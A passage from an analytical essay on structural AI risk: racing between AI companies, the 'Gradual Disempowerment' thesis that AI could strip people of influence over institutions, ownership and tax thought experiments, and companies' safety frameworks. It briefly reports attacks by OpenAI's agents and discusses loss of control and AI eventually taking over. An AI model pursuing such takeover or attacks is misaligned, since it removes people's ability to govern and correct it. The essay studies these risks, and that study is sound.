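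Amodei gave a different purpose for the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of the next model. The forecast does not measure whether Anthropic succeeded. He also called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the racing model, a company in that position gives up part of its lead to work on safety. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could reduce it by up to half, although continued research would make the loss smaller.

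Anthropic therefore had some choice, unlike Japan's leaders once Perry's steamships were in the bay. The delay does not show how much, because nobody yet knows what the company will lose by it. If Anthropic keeps its position after similar delays, the claim that no company can slow down alone without falling behind will look exaggerated.

On Wendt's account, a delay can also change what rivals expect of one another. Lifland similarly proposes that the United States pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. Like Gorbachev's concessions, such a pause might matter more for its effect on the other side than for the time it gained, but only if the other side believes it is a real concession. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished training some models and would have turned to other work anyway. Outsiders could not easily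 check, so Anthropic's rivals had limited reason to treat the delay as a concession.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Its leaders might believe that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. They would then expect stopping to make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. If every company believes that it is the careful one, most of them will be wrong, but each will have the same reason to continue.

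### What the rivals' agreement shows

The companies' public agreement is consistent with the structural account. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would welcome a rule that bound all of them, so a company could sincerely support a joint slowdown while racing as hard as before. The agreement does count against the cruder view that the companies race simply because their leaders want to go as fast as possible. It also shifts attention to the obstacles to coordination. Amodei says that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and one OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned competition law.

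A constructivist could point out that within a few months the leaders changed how they described their interests, while the number of companies and the value of winning stayed much the same. But new information about the danger could explain the change just as well. Amodei cites AI's growing role in research and the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and either would give a self-interested company more reason to fear an accident.

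The constructivist account better explains how Amodei treats China. He argues that pacing could allow more time for safety research without giving up the United States' lead. His November essay supports cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit its access to advanced chips. He asks American companies to see one another as partners in managing a danger, but he still presents China mainly as the rival that limits how far they can slow down. He may have good reasons for this distinction, but it is still a judgement about who counts as an opponent, and it affects how much caution seems possible.

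VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, concluded that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they're building". This matters for the objection about responsibility because the companies' leaders have said publicly that they know of the risk, and knowing of a risk is the first test of recklessness. They could still argue that they were justified in continuing, for instance because a less careful rival would have gone ahead.

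### Who sets the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected the idea that the companies needed a new system of rules. In September he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline AI developers, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies might want rules that keep out new competitors.

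The racing model gives this suspicion some support. A uniform limit suits the leader because, if every team slows down equally, the most capable team stays ahead and faces less danger of a disaster. In September, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic.

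Parts of the November plan are harder to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that federal rules should mostly be a minimum, that states should be free to go further, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection from regulation would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. Sacks's remedy would also leave much to the companies, because courts usually award damages after somebody has been hurt. Such damages are of little use against a disaster that kills the people who would sue.

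Karpf agrees with Sacks about the companies' interests but wants stronger government enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that evaluators who sit beside highly paid Anthropic staff and hope to be hired will find it hard to stay independent. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators mandatory, which answers part of this criticism. It would still matter who pays them and what they can do when a company ignores them.

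The word "frontier" also frames the problem around the most capable models, which a few companies build, so a proposal to pace the frontier is mainly about how fast those models improve. It would delay the companies' products somewhat without addressing objections to what they are building or who owns it. The structural analyst's usual question, how to stop competitors from cutting corners, doesn't address those objections either.

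People within AI safety also dispute how to define the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on preventing human extinction from AI, complained that the July letter presented AI as a great good needing a little extra care, when he thought it was more like an explosive. Mowshowitz considered this too harsh and defended the letter's vague wording because it let people with different fears sign. This dispute was real and public, but the letter's signatories all worked for AI companies and, by one count, made up only about 4 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

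Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that the pace should be decided democratically and that voters need much more information about what the companies are doing. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and argues that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. His three steps give that say to governments, which would get much of their information from companies and evaluators. A legislature could use the extra time to ask whether it wants a given kind of AI at all, but under Amodei's plan the debate would start from the assumption that development continues.

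## Gradual disempowerment and the question of who loses power

Amodei's plan for pacing AI relies on governments that answer to their voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove much of their reason to do so. In the catastrophe it describes, companies, governments and individuals each hand more work and decisions to AI because it suits them, until people can no longer influence the institutions they live under. This happens without any machine suddenly seizing power. The paper makes the most developed structural argument about how AI could end in permanent catastrophe. Krueger, who wanted his colleagues to stop calling such disasters accidents, is one of its six authors.

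### Why institutions have needed people

AI safety researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to the economy, culture and the state, which they consider "fairly aligned" now, for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, so they cannot neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

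"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the economy. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies pay people to work and sell things to them, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI may become better or cheaper at nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to. As wages fell, people would spend less, and companies would have less reason to produce for them. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to do without AI later.

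States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that antagonises its own security forces risks a coup. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with little risk to itself. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who passed them.

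The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas compete to spread, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. A small early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

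These institutions can correct one another, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can corrupt one another just as easily. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence legislators and the public. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then rely on the state for income when it no longer depends on them.

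Disempowerment could be relative, where people live comfortably but decide very little, or absolute, where AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. As in Critch's agent-agnostic processes, the outcome depends little on which company automates first.

### The evidence from history

Most of the historical evidence concerns states. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. They add that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education, which helped turn both into democracies two generations later. They contrast these states with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing everyone else or listening to them.

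This supports a tendency, but it does not show that dependence accounts for most of what governments do for people. South Korea's military rulers accepted direct presidential elections in 1987 after weeks of mass protest. The protesters may well have had leverage because the economy could not run without them, but somebody still had to organise the protests. Norway discovered oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, and it later put its oil income into a publicly owned fund. A government with a large income that does not depend on taxing wages need not abandon its citizens, at least if they have firm control of the government before that income arrives.

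*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses rentier states to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on jobs and services for citizens. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many citizens live well but have little say in how they are governed.

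### Who belongs to "humanity"

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the argument published at a 2025 machine learning conference, treats humanity as a single party throughout. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively", which leaves open how to judge alignment when people want different things. They note that much of the debate is about AI concentrating power "among a small group of humans", but they focus on the possibility that power passes to AI systems.

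A reader can still work out from the paper who loses what, and in what order. Wage earners lose their income and unions lose the threat of a strike, while AI companies gain money that they can spend on influencing policy. But the paper never combines these details into an account of winners and losers. Framing the contest as one between humanity and machines seems to put a factory owner on the same side as the workers she has just dismissed.

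The claim that institutions are fairly aligned today has the same weakness. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites evidence that rich Americans already influence government policy much more than other citizens do. The economist Wim Naudé thinks that the West increasingly resembles an oligarchy, and that regulating the digital economy will not protect democracy unless governments break up the oligarchy. People who have little influence now would experience gradual disempowerment as a continuation of their current situation.

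This is the objection about definitions, and the paper does not answer it. Other safety researchers have come closer to doing so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, names the owners of AI as the people whose economic power could become political power.

### An elite that no longer needs workers

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, finished the first version of his essay in the same week as *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the pressing problem is "not AI vs Humans, but rather Humans vs Humans". He describes a worst case that he considers unlikely but worth preparing for.

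It begins with government decisions. To stay ahead of China and revive economic growth, the United States exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and helps to finance and protect them. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies buy up their suppliers and many of their customers. Businesses that remain independent are also vulnerable, because once a business has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, its AI supplier can raise prices and take most of the profit. Carvalho calls this an AI black hole.

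The rich then stop needing everyone else. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but depended on them for food. Carvalho imagines a modern family that owns a car factory. It sells cars, pays several kinds of tax, and spends the profits on food, clothing and household staff. With sufficiently advanced AI, the family can convert the factory to make robots that farm, cook and clean for it. The family then no longer sells anything, so the state has no transaction to tax. The family lives at least as well as before, while its former workers, suppliers and customers get nothing from it.

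Carvalho relies on the same mechanism as Kulveit and colleagues, in which powerful institutions stop depending on ordinary people. But in Carvalho's account some people command the AI and profit from it, so he proposes different remedies. He wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any person or organisation controls. Currently they mostly ask whether a merger will harm consumers, for instance through higher prices.

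Carvalho gives the example of an investor who owns 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. The investor has that company buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and has each of those buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion, with a right to only about 30 per cent of their profits. If the companies are all in different industries, a regulator who checks market shares industry by industry will see nothing wrong. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, so that people without connections to the AI industry have seats.

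Competition policy would not restore the need for workers, however, because many small companies can dismiss their staff as thoroughly as one large company can. Carvalho accepts that if AI becomes cheap, the black hole is less likely but employers can still do without people.

### The same automation under two ownership rules

Suppose that 1,000 adults produce goods worth $100 million a year. They share $60 million equally as wages, and the other $40 million is profit. In one case, ten of them own all the companies. In the other, every adult holds an equal share of the companies, which nobody may sell. AI then takes over all the work and doubles output. Assuming the machines cost nothing to run, all income becomes profit.

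| Yearly income | Ten owners: each of the other 990 | Ten owners: each owner | Equal shares: every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $60,000 | $4.06 million | $100,000 |
| After automation | $0 | $20 million | $200,000 |

The technology and the job losses are the same under both ownership rules, and total income doubles. With ten owners, 99 per cent of people lose their entire income, whereas equal shares double everyone's income. An analyst who says that automation impoverished the workers therefore leaves out part of the cause, which is the property law.

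Ownership also affects whose taxes the government depends on. Suppose the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. Under the first rule, the 990 non-owners pay about 59 per cent of the tax before automation and none afterwards, so the government then has good reason to please the ten owners who pay all of it. Under the second rule, all 1,000 adults pay equal shares both before and after automation.

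Equal shares would leave one danger in place, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strong here. Before automation, a government that treated people badly enough to make them stop working would have lost most of its revenue. After automation, it could confiscate their shares without losing any output. People would depend for their income on a legal right they could no longer defend by withholding their labour. They would still be safer than under the first rule, because nobody would be rich enough to buy the government and everyone would have something to lose from confiscation.

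### Would the owners lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson raised the question of ownership from within the AI safety field. He argued that even if wages disappear, people will own the capital and receive the income, which AI can invest for them. He therefore expected a few people to gain extreme power, and did not see why everyone would lose it. He thought the leaders of the main countries and AI companies were few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He guessed that if researchers solved technical alignment, a loss of power by all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He described the post as rough notes after a couple of days' reading, so the figure is only his opinion.

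Davidson also proposed something close to the second ownership rule. The government would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing a new payment from the state each year.

Several of the paper's authors replied under the post. Kulveit argued that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them, so Davidson's remedy relies even more heavily on the state. He also doubted that owning income means controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how it is used, though his predecessors once had a large say. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The co-author also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada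 had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant observed that the laws restricting investment keep out AI systems at least as much as people. They therefore help the people who are allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's prediction.

One of the authors suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader might accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar bargains. That is possible, but it describes a choice by a few very powerful people, so calling it humanity's loss of control would hide who made the decision.

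Davidson granted that the paper had identified a distinct route to concentrated power, in which the rich let competition run without ever plotting to seize anything. So researchers in the field did ask who would gain, and the authors answered them publicly. This exchange supports the reply to the constructivists' objection about definitions more than the paper does.

### Whether companies have to replace people

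Kulveit and colleagues write of the pressures to automate, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise predicts that replacing human managers will soon seem inevitable, because a company that kept them would be at a disadvantage. This reasoning is close to Dafoe's theory of competition, and Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2015 paper.

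But one of the pressures that "Gradual Disempowerment" lists comes from law. Employers must pay workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social contributions, while they face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Suppose a worker and an AI system can do the same job equally well for $50,000 a year, but the employer must pay another $10,000 in contributions for the worker. The employer then saves $10,000 by automating. A legislature could remove that incentive by taxing both alike. If the price of the AI system later fell to $5,000, equal taxes would no longer save the job. Tax law can therefore hasten or delay replacement, but preventing it would require stronger measures where AI becomes very cheap.

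The law also decides who can own what AI produces. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes corporations that AI agents would run and humans would own. It considers the objection that these corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment, and answers that people would still be able to vote and to regulate AI. That answer is weak, because the objection rests on an argument about why votes might stop mattering. But the proposal shows that lawyers already treat the ownership of AI's earnings as something to design.

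Kulveit and colleagues propose legal measures of their own: compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind countries that did not. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals partly answer the objection about necessity, since Kulveit and colleagues treat the outcome as something people can change. They say much less about whether companies should build AI to replace workers in the first place.

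Carvalho briefly takes up that question and endorses a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to develop AI that makes workers more capable. But he thinks slowing AI down would be unwise and nearly impossible. He says this just after quoting the historian Karl Polanyi, who held that a community should slow any undirected change that is moving too fast. An analyst can thus treat ownership as a political choice and still take the pace of the technology as given.

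Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology and STS to make the objection about necessity directly. He calls the gradual disempowerment scenario technologically deterministic. In his reading, every feedback loop makes matters worse, the public hardly resists, and AI spreads similarly everywhere. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023, demanding rules on AI. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to form one political bloc and people who have lost work or autonomy to form another. The European Union, he suggests, might cope with the disruption better than the United States because of its welfare states. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the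 technology arrives.

His two blocs improve on "humanity" because they have opposed interests. The charge that the scenario ignores resistance is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress them. There is some evidence for this in research Carvalho cites, which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it.

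Jedlička's examples also support his opponents' case. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts. People would lose that kind of power if AI could do their work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

### Measuring the loss

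Researchers have begun to look for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users, for instance, asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

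The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. A company that trains its models to win approval may therefore unintentionally encourage such conversations. Structural analysts look for this kind of incentive.

Sharma and colleagues say almost nothing about who holds power in society. Because they could examine only single conversations, they defined people as empowered if they understand their situation accurately and act on their own values within it. By that standard, even a prisoner can be empowered, and a dismissed worker who knows exactly what has happened to her is not disempowered. They acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural than the condition they measured.

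Broader measures can also miss the distribution of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that this does not specify how influence is divided among people. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. In the example of the 1,000 adults, AI's share would rise from zero to 100 per cent under both ownership rules, although 990 people would lose their whole income under one and everyone's income would double under the other.

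## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, which sets structural risks aside

A company that builds AI cannot rewrite a country's property law or tax code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, leaves out structural risks for a similar reason. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, debated the word "accident" with Krueger, and Dafoe is one of its 30 authors, so unfamiliarity with the structural perspective cannot explain the omission.

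### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues consider only the ways AI could significantly harm humanity, and they group these by the kind of remedy each needs.

| Area | How the harm comes about | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | No |
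| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact in a harmful way | No |

Shah and colleagues add that a harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This is nearly the test from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, extended to AI systems. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for structural causes behind every kind of harm, including accidents, whereas Shah and colleagues use the test to define a separate kind of harm.

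The change matters most for mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of the plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to make severe cases very unlikely. But the grid company might skip a stage to keep its prices below a competitor's. Although Shah and colleagues accept that many real cases will combine several areas, their confidence in safety engineering assumes that companies will keep practising it under competition, and they have put competition outside the plan.

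The paper's overview diagram also describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". That phrase is about blame, whereas the test concerns only prevention. In the earlier example of five trading companies, none could have prevented the crash alone, yet all five had ignored warnings. Read charitably, the phrase could mean that several agents share the fault. Most readers will probably take it to mean that nobody is to blame, which Shah had feared the word "structural" would suggest.

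### The case for dividing the work

Shah and colleagues call structural risks a "much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach. The phrase refers to the variety of these risks, not their likelihood or severity. Shah and colleagues also say that structural risks will be much harder for an AI developer to address, because doing so often requires new norms or institutions.

Researchers who train and test models have no special skill in designing treaties or competition law, so it is sensible for them to work on what they can change. Google DeepMind employs other people, including Dafoe, to work on governance. There is also a democratic reason for restraint. Constructivists already question experts' authority and would hardly be reassured if Google's engineers set out to redesign society's institutions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal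 law, OpenAI makes the related argument that company policies and voluntary commitments are not enough, and that representative government should decide how society manages the risks.

Some technical work also helps people who address structural risks. If researchers learn to align a model with any target they choose, regulators can set targets that are hard to state precisely. For instance, a legislature could require AI financial advisers not to exploit customers' confusion, and expect developers to train their models to comply. But a company could use the same technique to make its adviser sell as many loans as possible, so the technique makes good regulation easier to carry out without making it more likely to pass.

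The objection to this division of labour is that Shah and colleagues' research programme would have been the same if they had left structural risks out, because the technical work that might help regulators was already there to deal with misuse and misalignment. The division also requires somebody else to take on structural risks, but the severe risks that OpenAI's proposal lists for government attention are cyberattacks, weapons, self-improving AI and loss of control, which are largely the ones OpenAI already tracks itself.

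Google is also part of the structure. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and they hope their paper will help companies agree on standards. But Google is one of the competitors, and each model it releases adds to the pressure on the others. It cannot end the race alone, but it can decide how to act in it. Amodei, who runs a competing company, writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, as well as on the societies that govern it.

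### What the companies track

A single technical paper may reasonably leave out structural risks, so the companies' own rules are a fairer test. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they look for in new models and what they will do if they find them. Current ones include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union.

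| Framework | Dangers tracked |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields, above all AI |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
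| OpenAI, Governance | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

OpenAI is rewriting the older of its two documents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three categories.

None of the four lists includes competition, market power or the company's own incentives. Google DeepMind mentions structural risks only as something automated AI research could make worse. Anthropic worries that automated research could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Both companies watch for faster or automated research, but neither has a separate threshold for who gains power from it.

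When a risk is on the list, a finding about it can require a company to act. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards. No finding about market power could trigger a similar requirement, because market power is not on the list.

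One reason is that the frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds as the first common element. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, severe, impossible with older tools, measurable by testing models, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Gradual disempowerment could meet every condition except measurability. In the example of the 1,000 adults, the outcome depended on who owned the machines, so no test of the machines could have predicted it.

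Despite that difficulty, the companies already measure some things that no test of a single model would reveal. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can depend on whether overall AI progress has become twice as fast as a baseline observed over at least three generations of models. A company could also track what share of a country's hospitals depend on its model, and promise to make switching to another supplier easy once that share passed some limit.

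OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is evidence for the objection about definitions. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework*. It said the danger did not fit its criteria, and that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", much as Shah and colleagues said of structural risks. Harmful manipulation then appeared in the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory. The company therefore has two different lists of serious dangers, partly because different people set the criteria.

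### Rivals as a reason to relax

All three companies' frameworks mention competitors, mostly as a reason a company may do less. Google DeepMind may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add little danger. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

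Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 80 per cent. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could drop to 85 per cent. Google DeepMind's framework does not even require the company's safeguards to remain stronger than the rival's. Each decision might add little risk by itself, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest, which a structural analyst would recognise as a race to the bottom.

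Anthropic went further by changing its commitments. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy included a commitment to pause. It required Anthropic to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans of its own and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not yet happened.

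Structural reasoning therefore did change a company's behavior, by giving it grounds to withdraw a promise. Judging by the racing model, this reasoning may be correct. But the company benefits even from an accurate description of the race, because the description excuses it from a burdensome duty.

### An existing commitment about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy shows that a developer can make commitments about competition. If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to be at least as careful as they are, delaying if necessary. If a competitor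 adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

The promise to match careful competitors is a direct response to the prisoner's dilemma. If Google and OpenAI made it too, and each company could check the others, caution by one would give the rest a reason to be cautious instead of a chance to overtake. This weakens the argument that structural risks are beyond a developer's reach, because a company that can achieve little by acting alone can still say in advance what it will do if others act.

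But the promises to delay do not cover the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor careful competitors, so it is free to continue. It says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and its six-week delay shows that it sometimes slows down without being bound to.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell when the promises apply. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model probably had not met it. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means or when they will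 arrive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

Commitments about a company's own incentives are rarer still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. On that reading, Anthropic is funding a danger that it also monitors. Its policy provides a partial check when it justifies a decision by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. It must then publish how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.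 Google DeepMind leaves comparable decisions to internal bodies, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the framework's governance section thin.

A fuller commitment could work like the existing thresholds, but a commercial decision would trigger it. Whenever a company weakened a safeguard or shortened a safety test to meet a launch date or cut costs, it would have to record the reason and report it to outside reviewers. Somebody whose pay did not depend on the launch would then have to approve the change. Under this rule, Uber would have had to justify to outside reviewers its decision to cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

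## Structural risks in the International AI Safety Report and European Union rules

Companies choose which dangers to list in their own safety frameworks, so the omission of market power is unsurprising. Public lists test the objection about definitions better, because their writers are supposed to serve everyone. The International AI Safety Report summarises the science for governments, and the European Union's Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with EU law. Both use the word "systemic", but with different meanings.

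### Who writes the international report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. His team published *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in May 2024 and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

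The British government's AI Security Institute and Bengio's research institute, Mila, provide the report's secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, but the writers decided what to include. Neither edition recommends policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft reviewed both editions, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Neither list of reviewers includes a trade union, although the labour market comes first among the systemic risks in both editions. The 2026 edition lists NASSCOM, which represents Indian technology companies, as a civil society reviewer.

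People who understood structural risk contributed to the report. The 2026 writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their critic Tom Davidson. Dafoe, Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the informal reviewers. The sociologist Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser to both editions.

### From six systemic risks to two

Both editions sort risks into three categories. Malicious use means people using AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks. Malfunctions cover harm that users do not intend, from false medical advice to people losing control of AI. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI in society and the economy.

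These categories resemble misuse, accidents and structure, but "systemic" is broader than "structural". For example, Bengio counted privacy as a systemic risk in 2025. But if a model leaks personal data, its developer could often have prevented the leak by acting alone, so the leak is not a structural risk under the counterfactual test.

| Systemic risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
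| Labour market | Yes | Yes |
| Global divide in AI research and development | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | No, but single points of failure appear in the chapter on risk management |
| Environment | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
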